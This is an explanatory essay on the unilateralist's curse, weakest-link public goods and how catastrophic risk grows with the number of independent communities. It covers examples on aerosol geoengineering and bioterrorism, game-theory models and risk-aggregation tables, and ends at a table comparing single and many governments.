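# Weakest links and the unilateralist's curse: catastrophic risk among many autonomous communities

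## Autonomous communities and harms that any one of them can cause

Some actions have effects that nobody can escape, and any one of many separate groups could take them alone. Everyone's safety then depends on whichever group is the most careless, the most optimistic, or the most willing to let others bear the harm.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can lower the earth's average temperature by releasing sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space when they are high in the atmosphere. Each nation decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. The average temperature falls by almost 1°C, and the nineteen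 nations that refused have to live in the changed climate too.

The figure of twenty is an assumption, and probably too high for the real technology. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century, though they do not regard it as sensible. It would need a fleet of perhaps several hundred specialised high-altitude aircraft, which do not exist yet. About ten states have the aerospace industry to build them, but Horton and his colleagues think that only the United States and China could carry the programme through against strong opposition. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, wrote that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it for about eight billion dollars a year, "if unopposed". That condition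 explains much of the disagreement, because the number of actors that can cause a global effect alone depends on who can stop them as well as on the technology. If the superpowers could not coerce the other states, the count would rise from two to about ten.

### Communities and the goods they share

An autonomous community is a group that sets its own rules and answers to no higher authority on most matters. It may be a town, a state or a future settlement in space. A minimal framework is a small set of common rules that leaves such communities otherwise free to live as they choose.

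The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick's framework enforces peaceful coexistence among communities that people form voluntarily, and protects each person's freedom to join and leave (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). Each community can be as socialist or as traditional as its members like. A more recent version is Scott Alexander's thought experiment about an archipelago of small, diverse nations. In unifixion's summary, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a world institution may override these nations only to guarantee that people can leave them. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, judges that among several research communities concerned with the long-term future, Nozick's vision has arguably come closest to a consensus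 about what a good society would look like after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board).

A right to leave protects people from their own community much more than from other communities. Nozick's thought experiment has people imagine whole worlds and move to the ones they prefer. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader points out that possible worlds are isolated, while real associations impinge on each other. Bader is concerned there with coercion, but the observation also applies to a drifting aerosol or an escaped pathogen. A citizen of the twentieth nation who dislikes its climate policy can emigrate, but citizens of the other nineteen cannot escape that policy's effects by moving.

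Economists call things that people share in this way public goods. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Nobody can opt out of a public good, either. People may want different amounts of national defence, but they all get the amount their country produces.

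Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, use "global public goods" for goods whose benefits extend across countries, across rich and poor, and even across generations, and public "bads" for things that spread costs instead. A harm that crosses every border is a global public bad, so safety from it is a global public good. Writers who favour pluralism can accept this. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) stresses how differently cultures understand even survival, but still treats a lower risk of human extinction as a global public good. It also notes the usual problem of free-riding, in which each actor is tempted to benefit from the safety others provide while contributing less than its own share.

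People supply some public goods by contributing and others by holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases that call for resources from cases that call for constraint, such as limiting pollution. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* likewise has separate chapters on "mutual restraint" and on goods that depend on the states that contribute least. Safety from a shared catastrophe usually requires both contribution and restraint. A community that works with dangerous pathogens has to pay for containment and refrain from releasing them.

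### How actions combine and how judgements combine

Two different things go by the name of aggregation, and much confusion follows from mixing them up.

A composition rule, which economists call a social composition function, describes how separate actions combine into one shared outcome. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economic theory had traditionally assumed a simple sum, and described two other rules. Greenhouse gas emissions follow the sum, since a tonne warms the planet equally whoever emits it. Polio eradication is closer to a minimum, which economists call a weakest-link good, because the disease survives as long as one country fails to stamp it out. The search for a vaccine can be closer to a maximum, which Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule, because the best laboratory's success may serve everybody.

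A decision rule describes how separate judgements combine, by agreement, into one decision. Majority vote is a decision rule, and so is unanimity.

In the twenty-nation case the composition rule is a maximum, because one full-scale release is enough. Suppose the twenty nations agree beforehand to abide by a majority vote. With the same opinions, the proposal fails by nineteen votes to one and nobody releases anything. One release would still be enough, and the twentieth nation still has its aircraft, but it no longer acts on its own estimate. The agreement protects the others only while that nation keeps to it. Bostrom and colleagues consider a nation that wants a vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The decision rule has no effect on such a nation, so the composition rule alone determines the outcome.

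The two can be distinguished by how many approvals a release requires. Among twenty nations, majority rule requires eleven and unanimity requires twenty. Without any agreement, one is enough. That threshold follows from the physics rather than from anyone's choice, and it has the same effect as a voting rule under which a single "yes" carries the motion. Unanimity has its own fault, the spoiler case, in which one objector can block something that would have been good for everyone. The word "veto" can also cause confusion. Hirshleifer writes that under the weakest-link rule each individual has a veto on the total, but individuals exercise this veto through their conduct rather than a vote. For example, a country can block the eradication of polio by letting the disease circulate.

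It may seem odd that a minimum describes the eradication of polio while a maximum describes the aerosol release, when both leave everyone at the mercy of one actor. The two are the same exposure, measured once as safety and once as harm. Give each community *i* a level of care *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it will certainly not trigger the harm. If safety *S* follows the weakest link, then

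*S* = min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ).

Now call 1 − *c*ᵢ the community's willingness to trigger the harm, whatever the source of that willingness. The shortfall in safety is

1 − *S* = max(1 − *c*₁, …, 1 − *c*ₙ),

which is the willingness of the most willing actor. Suppose that nineteen communities have a care level of 0.9 and one has 0.2. Average care is 0.865, which sounds reassuring, but safety is 0.2. If the nineteen all become perfectly careful, the average rises to 0.96 and safety stays at 0.2.

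The formula is an idealisation that fits best when each community either will or will not act, and all that matters is whether any of them does. When care only reduces the chance of an accident, even careful communities add some risk, so total safety is lower than that of the least safe community.

### Three reasons why one community might trigger a harm

Nothing so far explains why the twentieth nation behaves differently from the rest. At least three explanations are possible, and they require different theories.

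The twentieth nation might be careless or have an accident. For example, it might intend only a small trial but, through poor controls, cause a large release that nobody wanted. The useful questions in such cases are how much each community spends on precautions and what would make it spend more. The economics of weakest-link goods studies these questions. Hirshleifer found, mildly encouragingly, that underprovision tends to be less severe under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together. Accidents also happen to communities that take every reasonable precaution, and the relevant theory for those accidents is plain probability.

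A community might also cause harm through an honest mistake, which is the case Bostrom and colleagues intend their example to illustrate. All twenty nations want what is best for the world, and each estimates the net benefit of releasing the aerosols. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the release would in fact be harmful, one nation that overestimates the benefit enough will still go ahead, and the more nations there are making estimates, the more likely it is that one of them will make an error that large. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting excess of action the unilateralist's curse. It arises in their model even when all the nations are equally reasonable, none is selfish, and they have no general bias towards optimism.

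Finally, the twentieth nation might be right about the effects and want them anyway. Weitzman imagines governments under intense domestic pressure, as Bangladesh faces flooding or heat damages Indian crops, while much of the rest of the world fears the remedy. Aerosols are so cheap that whoever wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone, which Weitzman calls the free-driver problem. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* recounts the opening of Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which India dims the sun alone after a heatwave kills twenty million people. It reports that Craig Martin and Scott Moore refuse to dismiss such a scenario as fiction. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* is more sceptical, on the grounds that powerful countries would face constraints that reduce their incentive to act alone.

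In cases like these there is no error to correct, because the parties want different things. Heyen et al. (2018) found in their model of climate intervention that the outcome depends crucially on the asymmetry between countries' temperature preferences. Interests can also clash when everybody wants the same thing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race, with artificial general intelligence as its main case, in which the winner takes a concentrated prize and all the players share the harm from a catastrophe. Under some conditions, rational rivals deploy early even though they expect the venture to have negative value. In this model, raising the risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which they deploy against the common interest, rather than deterring them.

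These explanations can overlap. A community that skimps on containment because most of the victims would live elsewhere is both careless and self-interested. One episode can also have several causes. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus, and one of them reveals it at a conference in the sincere belief that disclosure is for the best. Outsiders may be unable to tell sincere motives from self-interest. Bostrom and colleagues note that vetoes in the United Nations Security Council presumably reflect national interests in some cases and different estimates of the common good in others, but governments often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good.

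The distinction still matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Sharing data may persuade a mistaken nation to change course, but it won't sway a nation that already understands the data and is losing land to the sea. A majority vote can cancel out errors among people who want the same thing, but when interests conflict it gives the decision to the larger side, which may be content to let Bangladesh flood. Neither remedy prevents accidents such as a valve failure.

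### Whether more communities mean more danger

Under the minimum rule, adding a community can never raise safety. If the new community is at least as careful as the least careful existing one, safety stays the same; otherwise it falls. A new community that lacks the means to cause the harm doesn't affect safety, so only the number of capable communities matters.

A unified world would not necessarily be safer. Unification replaces the least careful of twenty governments with a single government that could be more or less careful. If the least careful of the twenty has a care level of 0.6 and the single government has a level of 0.5, unification increases the risk.

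Leaving each community to govern its own members does not solve the problem either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws where no international law exists recreates the problem between nations, since the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Any solution must therefore include a rule that binds all the communities, and a minimal framework could in principle contain one. It remains open whether a few common rules, confined to the dangers that cross every border, can remove the added risk while leaving the communities independent in everything else.

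## Weakest-link goods in economic theory

Hirshleifer explained the minimum rule with an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia, threatened by a rising sea. In the version in *Flooding and weak link game* (2012), four people own the land, and each decides how much effort to put into the dike along their own stretch of coast. The island stays dry only if all four build high, because a low section anywhere lets in the sea, which floods everybody.

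Let *x*ᵢ be the height of owner *i*'s dike and *X* the protection that everyone gets. As formulas, the three composition rules are:

- sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Varian points out in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that how well walls protect a city may depend on the total work the builders put in, the lowest point of the wall, or the highest of several walls.

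### Why every common level is an equilibrium

Suppose a metre of protection is worth 2 to every owner on Anarchia, and a metre of dike costs its builder 1. Owner *i* then receives 2 × min(*x*₁, …, *x*₄) − *x*ᵢ. The table gives one owner's payoff for each height they might choose.

| Own height | Lowest other dike: 0 | Lowest other dike: 1 | Lowest other dike: 2 | Lowest other dike: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
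| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

In every column, an owner does best by matching the lowest of the other dikes. Four dikes of 3 metres are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no owner can gain by changing their own choice alone. Four dikes of 2 metres, four of 1 metre, and no dikes at all are also equilibria. All the owners prefer the equilibrium with 3-metre dikes, where each gets a payoff of 3, and the worst for all of them is having no dikes, where each gets nothing.

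Ordinary free riding arises if protection equals the average height of the four dikes instead of the minimum. Four dikes of 3 metres still give everyone 3 metres of protection, but an extra metre from one owner now raises protection by only a quarter of a metre. That is worth 0.5 to the owner and costs 1, so each owner does best to build nothing, whatever the others do. Under the minimum rule, an owner who cuts a metre from the common height saves 1 and loses 2, so nobody gains by shirking. The owners can still end up with no dikes if each expects someone else to build nothing.

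That fear becomes more reasonable as the number of owners on the island grows. Suppose that each of the other owners will build either to 3 metres or not at all, independently of one another. Building to 3 metres costs 3 and returns 6 if all the others do it too, so it is better than building nothing only if the chance that they all build exceeds one half. Each neighbour must therefore be at least 79% likely to build if there are four owners, and almost 99% likely if there are fifty.

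Hirshleifer expected the best equilibrium to prevail, and Varian offers a reason. When players move in turn and can see earlier moves, only the best equilibrium remains, because early movers know that later ones will match them. Visible commitments can therefore overcome mistrust. The prediction is less certain without them, and *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) notes that experiments have given it only qualified support.

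### When the owners differ

Identical owners want dikes of the same height, but real communities differ in what protection costs them. Let *X* run from 0 to 1 and let its benefit to each owner be *X* − *X*²/2, so that each extra unit of protection is worth less than the last. An owner who pays *c*ᵢ per unit of height wants everyone to build to 1 − *c*ᵢ. If three owners have a cost of 0.2 and the fourth, whose coast is rocky, has a cost of 0.6, the three want a height of 0.8 and the fourth wants 0.4.

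Cornes and Hartley prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, every common level from zero up to the lowest preferred level is an equilibrium, and no higher level is. Here the highest equilibrium is 0.4, but the four owners' total payoff is greatest at 0.7. Moving from 0.4 to 0.7 would raise the payoff of each of the three by 0.075 and lower the fourth's by 0.045. The fourth owner therefore won't make the move unprompted, and even perfect trust among the owners would get the island only to 0.4.

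Hirshleifer published a correction in 1985 that bears on this gap. One diagram in the 1983 paper showed the preferences of two contributors incorrectly. The lines joining outcomes that you rank equally should have been straight, because raising a neighbour's dike does nothing for you when it is already higher than yours. The argument still holds after the correction. The equilibrium is still the highest level that both parties will match. Between that level and the one the keener party wants, one party can gain only at the other's expense, and the efficient level lies somewhere in that range.

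### What happens as communities multiply

Suppose that each of *N* communities has a care level that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them exceed some level *t* is (1 − *t*)ᴺ. The expected minimum is the integral of that chance from 0 to 1:

E[min] = ∫₀¹ (1 − *t*)ᴺ d*t* = 1/(*N* + 1).

This comes to about 0.17 for 5 communities and 0.02 for 50, while average care stays at 0.5. If the numbers are the levels of care that communities would prefer, as on the island, then 1/(*N* + 1) is the expected level in the best equilibrium, and mistrust can only lead to a lower one.

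Safety depends heavily on the bottom of the range. If care levels fall between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum is 0.83 for 5 communities and 0.80 for 50, so adding 45 communities reduces safety only slightly. A common floor has a similar effect. If care levels span the full range but a minimal framework raises every community below 0.5 to 0.5, average care rises from 0.5 to 0.625, while the safety of 50 communities rises from 0.02 to about 0.5.

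Varian gets a compatible result from a model in which agents choose their effort. The motivating case is computer security, where the probability that a shared system works depends on what each programmer and administrator does. Each agent weighs the value of a working system against the cost of effort. Under the sum rule, where reliability depends on total effort, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines reliability and everyone else free-rides. Under the minimum rule, where reliability depends on the lowest effort, the agent with the lowest ratio determines it. If costs vary among agents, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include agents with very high and very low ratios.

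If the agents are identical, however, Varian finds that their number makes no difference under the minimum rule, and that the level of care they choose for themselves is also the socially best one. In this model, only differences in the costs and benefits of taking care over the shared hazard cause harm. A world designed to let communities differ need not have this problem, because two communities can disagree about property, worship and schooling and still have the same reasons to guard a laboratory.

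Varian's comforting result for identical agents needs the rule to be an exact minimum. Many real cases lie between the minimum and the sum. Hirshleifer's correction describes a family of such rules, in which the lowest contribution counts most and each higher one counts for less. Cornes and Hartley study another family,

*X* = (*x*₁^ρ + … + *x*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

which gives the sum when ρ = 1 and approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity. For the rules in this range that they analyse, there is exactly one equilibrium, which removes the problem of choosing among many. One might hope that, as the rule gets closer to a minimum, this single equilibrium would approach the best one. It doesn't. In their example *n* identical players each have income *w*, and α measures how much they care about private consumption. All of them would like a level of *w*/(α + 1), but the equilibrium tends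 to *w*/(α*n* + 1). With *w* and α both equal to 1, everyone would like 0.5 and gets 0.17 if there are 5 players and 0.02 if there are 50. (The match with the expected minimum above is a coincidence.)

When everyone contributes equally under a nearly-minimum rule, a small increase by one player raises the shared level by only about 1/*n* as much as the same increase by all. Each player therefore has the usual incentive to free ride, because they must supply the whole increase themselves but raise the shared level only slightly. Catastrophic accidents may well be of this kind, since extra care at any laboratory, not just the least careful one, helps a little, and most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

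### Hidden costs

The landowners so far know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, suppose instead that each player knows only its own. Extra effort is wasted unless everyone else contributes at least as much, so each player discounts its value by the probability that they will. With the same benefit function as on the island, and under a condition on how costs are distributed, a player with cost *c* contributes

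*g*(*c*) = 1 − *c*/*H*(*c*)

in the best equilibrium, where *H*(*c*) is the probability that all the other players have lower costs. The expected level of the good is then 1 − *n* × E[*c*], where E[*c*] is the average cost.

The expected level given by that formula falls quickly as players are added. In one distribution from their example, most costs are low and the average is 0.2. The expected level is then 0.6 with two players, 0.2 with four and zero with five. If the players knew one another's costs, the levels would be 0.67, 0.5 and 0.44. Much of the loss therefore comes from uncertainty about the other players rather than from actual reluctance to contribute.

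Barbieri and Malueg show that if players can announce their exact costs beforehand, honesty is an equilibrium and they do as well as if the costs had been public. A player who exaggerates its costs gains nothing and risks lowering the level below what it wants. But when players can report only whether their situation is broadly favourable, they cannot all be sincere in equilibrium. A community's general assurance that it takes safety seriously seems closer to this vague report than to an exact announcement. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, add that a better distribution of costs for even one player benefits everybody. This gives the others a motive to share technology with that player, although in some cases the transfer achieves nothing.

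### Helping the weakest member

If the least careful community is poor rather than indifferent, its richer neighbours may gain by paying for its precautions. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, solve a model in which two countries divide their wealth between private consumption and their own contributions to a weakest-link good. Suppose the rich country has wealth of 9 and the poor one has 3. Suppose also that each values consumption and protection equally, so that its payoff is the square root of their product and it will spend up to half its wealth on protection.

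Without aid, the poor country spends 1.5 on protection and the rich one matches it. If the rich country gives away 1 in cash, the poor country has 4 and spends 2, and protection rises to 2. The rich country's payoff rises from 3.35 to 3.46, so it has reason to give even without altruism. Half of the gift goes to the poor country's private consumption. The result is the same if the rich country instead spends the 1 on building dikes in the poor country, because the poor country cuts its own spending on dikes from 1.5 to 1 and consumes the difference.

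The form of the gift matters when the wealth gap is wider. If the rich country has 10 and the poor one has 2, the best cash gift again brings protection to 2. With aid in kind, the rich country builds both dikes itself, to a level of 2.5, and both countries end up better off than with cash. If the poorer country has more than a third of the combined wealth, the richer one gains nothing by giving. In a laboratory experiment by Lei and colleagues, in-kind gifts did better when the gap was large, and cash did better when it was small.

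Vicary and Sandler (2002), whose two-stage game Lei and colleagues adapted, found that when the two countries are equally efficient at producing the good, cash may leave both better off than gifts in kind. Caparrós and Finus (2016), reviewing this literature in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, note that the argument for cash is stronger if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor. A community that knows its own laboratories may spend a safety budget better than a foreign agency would.

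Free riding returns when there are several potential donors. In a 2009 review of Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, J. Anomaly agreed that weakest links give rich states a reason to help poor ones, but objected that they also give each rich state a reason to leave the helping to others. Caparrós and Finus analyse agreements that might overcome this problem. They find that identical players need no agreement, but unequal players do, and theirs fails without transfers. If the transfers are well designed, some kinds of inequality even make it easier to keep every player in the agreement.

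Their test is whether an agreement's total payoff is enough to give each member what it could get by leaving. An agreement among all four landowners fails. At the efficient level of 0.7, their payoffs add up to 0.98. But an owner with low costs who left could expect the other three to settle on 0.67, and would then get 0.31 without paying anybody. Three such payoffs, plus the 0.08 that the fourth owner would get alone, come to 1.01. A deal between the fourth owner and one of the others passes. It raises the island's level to 0.6, and the remaining two owners benefit without paying.

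Liability is an alternative to generosity, and Varian shows that its form matters too. Under strict liability, an agent that causes a failure must compensate the others, however careful it was. Agents who expect full compensation have no reason to take care. This is harmless when one agent can do all the work, but a weakest-link system needs everyone's effort. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule for such systems, under which a court sets a standard of due care and only those who fall short of it pay damages. The standard also gives everyone an obvious level of care to coordinate on. Autonomous communities would need a body that could observe their care and collect the damages, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody able to pay.

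### Private walls and forgone benefits

Some problems that look like weakest links are not. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a landowner on Anarchia can build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland boundary. On a square island with two owners, each has two sides' worth of coast, so a complete private wall takes three. An owner who builds one stays dry whatever the neighbour does. Private protection is wasteful, since the two owners build five sides between them where four would have enclosed the whole island, but it means that the lowest dike no longer determines how well everyone is protected.

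No community can protect itself from a cooler climate, and it can only partly protect itself from pathogens. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good. He expects countries to spend less on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention and cannot count on the others.

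The difficulty is more serious when taking care means giving something up. A high dike costs its owner only money, but a community that refrains from a dangerous technology may give up energy, a medical advance or a weapon. Barrett's classification, as AI Impacts (2016) describes it, separates these two situations. A global public good may depend on a single best effort, on the weakest link, on aggregate effort, on mutual restraint or on coordination. Defence against asteroids depends on a single best effort, since one capable country is enough. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on mutual restraint, which is hard to secure because many countries have strong reasons to keep a deterrent.

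Barrett's chapter treats mutual restraint as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody defected. Barrett also applies a useful test to disease eradication, asking whether the last country would be better off doing its part once all the others have done theirs. If so, the countries have a coordination problem; if not, even though all would gain from success, they have a prisoners' dilemma and need enforcement.

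A problem can be a weakest-link problem even when the contribution consists entirely of restraint. Suppose that four communities each value their shared safety at 2, that a single use of some technology destroys it for all of them, and that using the technology brings a private gain of 1. When the other three hold back, the last community prefers to hold back too, since 2 is more than 1. If the private gain is 3 instead, the last community will use the technology. But if all four can have that gain at once, they are better off with the technology than without it, so there is no dilemma.

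A prisoners' dilemma requires a further condition, such as a gain that shrinks when others take it too. A weapon might be worth 3 to a community if no other has it, but only 0.5 to each if they all do. Each community then prefers to arm whatever the others do, so they all end up with 0.5 when they could have had 2. Harm that grows with every additional user can also create a prisoners' dilemma. If only one community is tempted, the situation is closer to the free-driver problem. Suppose that community gains 3 by going ahead while the others gain nothing. By refraining, it would give up 1 and save the other three a total of 6, so they could pay it to refrain and still be better off.

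The weakest-link label fits when a community would choose to be careful if it could afford to and were sure the others would be careful too. Information, visible commitments and outside help may be enough, and the help need not come with conditions, because the recipient already wants to be careful. In a prisoners' dilemma, a community may spend unconditional money on the weapon itself. Restraint then depends on detecting and penalising breaches, or on making payment conditional on restraint.

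Penalties are harder to sustain among many communities. Barrett argues that countries which punish a defector by withdrawing their own contributions also hurt themselves, and that the threat becomes less believable as the number of countries grows. For a hazard that one actor can release, retaliating in kind would be absurd because it would mean a second release. The penalty has to come from another part of the relationship, such as trade.

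One laboratory can present both problems. A government may welcome foreign money for air filters and staff training at a site that handles dangerous pathogens, but refuse to end a line of research there because it hopes for an advantage over a rival. More money for filters will not change its mind, but it might stop the research under an agreement that also binds the rival and has inspections both sides trust.

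## How total risk grows with the number of independent actors

Air filters, trained staff and inspections make an accident at a dangerous laboratory less likely but cannot rule one out. The minimum rule leaves out this remaining risk, which grows with the number of communities even if all are equally careful.

### How small risks add up

Let *p* be the per-actor risk, here the probability that one actor causes the catastrophe in a given year. That actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose that *N* actors all have the same *p*, and that an accident at one makes accidents at the others neither more nor less likely. The probability that all of them get through the year is then (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the total risk is

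*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

In the table, *p* is 0.001, so a single actor would cause a catastrophe about once in a thousand years. The last column gives the per-actor risk that would keep the total at 1% a year.

| Actors | Total risk in a year | Total risk in a century | Time until the risk reaches one half | Per-actor risk for a total of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 years | 1 in 100 |
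| 10 | 1.0% | 63% | 69 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 7 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 8 months | 1 in 100,000 |

The same percentages recur because total risk depends only on the number of actors multiplied by the number of years. Ten actors over a century run the same risk as a thousand actors in one year.

To keep the total risk from *N* independent actors at *R*, each actor's risk must be 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*N*), which is close to *R*/*N* when *R* is small. If the number of actors grows tenfold, each actor's risk must therefore fall to about a tenth of what it was. Long-term survival also requires the total risk to keep falling, because a world with a constant risk of 1% a year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. If the annual risk starts at 1% and drops by a tenth every year, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 90%. If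 the number of communities doubles every generation, per-actor risk must more than halve every generation for the total to fall.

When actors have different risks, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). For small risks this is nearly *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ, so accidents roughly follow the sum rule rather than the minimum rule. Suppose nineteen careful communities each have a risk of 0.1% and a careless one has a risk of 1%. The total is 2.9%, and the careless community accounts for only about a third of it. Halving its risk would cut the total by about half a percentage point, while halving the risk of all nineteen careful communities would cut it by almost a full point. The least careful community dominates the total only if its risk exceeds that of all the others combined.

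### When the actors are individuals

*N* could be far larger than the number of governments if individuals can cause the catastrophe. Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) applies the formula to this case. *E* is the number of people able to end civilisation with biotechnology, and *P* is the probability that each of them does so in a given year. Civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), which is approximately e^(−*EPy*). This probability falls to one half when *EPy* = ln 2, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

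Sotos draws on data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate *E*. Suppose, for illustration, that *E* is 180,000. A median of 100 years then implies

*P* = 0.7/(180,000 × 100) ≈ 0.00000004,

or about 1 in 26 million per person per year. Over a forty-year career, that is a chance of roughly 1 in 650,000 that a given scientist ends civilisation. For a median of 1,000 years, the yearly figure would have to be 1 in 260 million. Sotos concludes that human civilisation's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people's psychology and society.

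Two decades without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against so high a *P*, because even if the median is a century, the chance of getting through any twenty years without one is 87%. *E* is uncertain too. Publishing in a relevant field shows expertise, but building and spreading a pathogen that ends civilisation may take a range of skills that few authors have. If *E* were only 1,800, the same *P* would give a median of 10,000 years. Better tools could raise *E* by giving the ability to people who have never published.

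Sotos and Cooper (2013, *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*) both use this danger to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, although there is no obvious reason why Earth should be special. Cooper argues that every community of organisms that reaches the space age soon uses its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's model, the number of civilisations halves with each median lifetime, so only one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 median lifetimes.

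That result holds only if every civilisation keeps running the same risk. If one in a hundred finds a lasting defence against engineered pathogens, about one in a hundred survives, no matter how much time passes. The same objection applies to Cooper's claim about every community. Cooper also discusses how humans might prevent such an attack, which assumes that the outcome is not inevitable.

### Unequal risks and shared uncertainty

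For a given average risk, differences between actors make survival less likely. If 100 actors each have a 0.01 risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 37%. If 50 of them have no risk and the other 50 have a risk of 0.02, the chance is 36%. The effect is tiny when every individual risk is small, but becomes serious when the risk is concentrated in a few actors. If two actors each have a risk of 0.5 and the other 98 have none, the average is still 0.01, but the chance of survival is only 25%.

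Uncertainty about a risk that everybody shares has the opposite effect. Suppose that the 100 actors are all alike, and that nobody knows whether *p* is 0 or 0.02, with equal odds. The average is again 0.01. But if *p* is 0, all the actors are harmless together, and if it is 0.02, survival has a probability of 13%. The overall chance of survival is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 57%,

compared with 37% when *p* is known to be 0.01. Anyone who puts a best guess for *p* into the formula will therefore overstate the danger. The long-run difference is larger still. With *p* fixed at 0.01, the chance of survival heads towards zero as the years pass, whereas in the uncertain case it never drops below one half.

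Many hazards are of this kind, because the uncertainty is about nature rather than about any particular community. Whether a modified virus can spread between people, for example, does not depend on which laboratory holds it. Each safe year is also some evidence that the hazard is not real. In the example, one safe year raises the probability that *p* is 0 from 50% to 88%. This evidence is weaker than it looks if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record would find no catastrophe in it.

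### Near misses and common causes

Near misses leave a more useful record, and they can also change the risk. Suppose that one serious accident in ten ends in catastrophe and the other nine are near misses. If communities never learn from the near misses, a catastrophe will eventually happen. If the first near miss frightens every community into permanently removing the fault, the total chance of a catastrophe is 10%, however many communities there are. More communities only make the first accident happen sooner. If it takes five near misses before every community acts, the chance is 41%.

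Learning of this kind works only if communities hear about one another's accidents. A community may hide an embarrassing leak, and the others then keep running the risk it revealed. A minimal framework that required communities to report accidents could therefore lower total risk while leaving them free to choose their own safety rules, though it would not help against a hazard whose first accident leaves no one able to learn from it.

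Accidents can also share a cause. Suppose 100 laboratories have all bought the same valve, and the whole batch has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The total risk is then 1%, because the valves all fail together or not at all. If each laboratory used a different valve with an independent 1% chance of failing, the total risk would be about 63%, even though each laboratory's own risk would be the same.

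The comparison reverses when only one community needs to survive. Ten refuges that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail with probability one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they share a fatal flaw. Varied communities should therefore have more scattered accidents than uniform ones, and fewer that strike all of them at once. This helps prevent the loss of every community when disasters stay local, but it is a disadvantage when any single accident reaches everyone.

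Dependence may also raise the individual risks. If one community resumes a dangerous programme, its rivals may conclude that holding back is pointless and do the same.

### What *N* counts

Dividing a population into more communities does not necessarily increase the total risk. Suppose that 100 million people live in *N* communities of equal size, and that each person has the same tiny probability *q* of causing a catastrophe. Doubling the number of communities halves the population of each, which almost exactly halves its risk. The total risk stays at 1 − (1 − *q*)^100,000,000, which does not depend on *N*. Sotos's model works this way because it counts capable people regardless of where they live.

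Borders affect total risk when each community decides what its members may do. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could do a certain kind of research, and each one that does has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Each government has a 20% chance of permitting the research, decides independently of the others, and never revisits its decision.

| | Risk in the first year | Risk over a century |
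|---|---|---|
| One government for all 1,000 laboratories | 1.9% | 20% |
| 100 governments with ten laboratories each | 2.0% | 85% |
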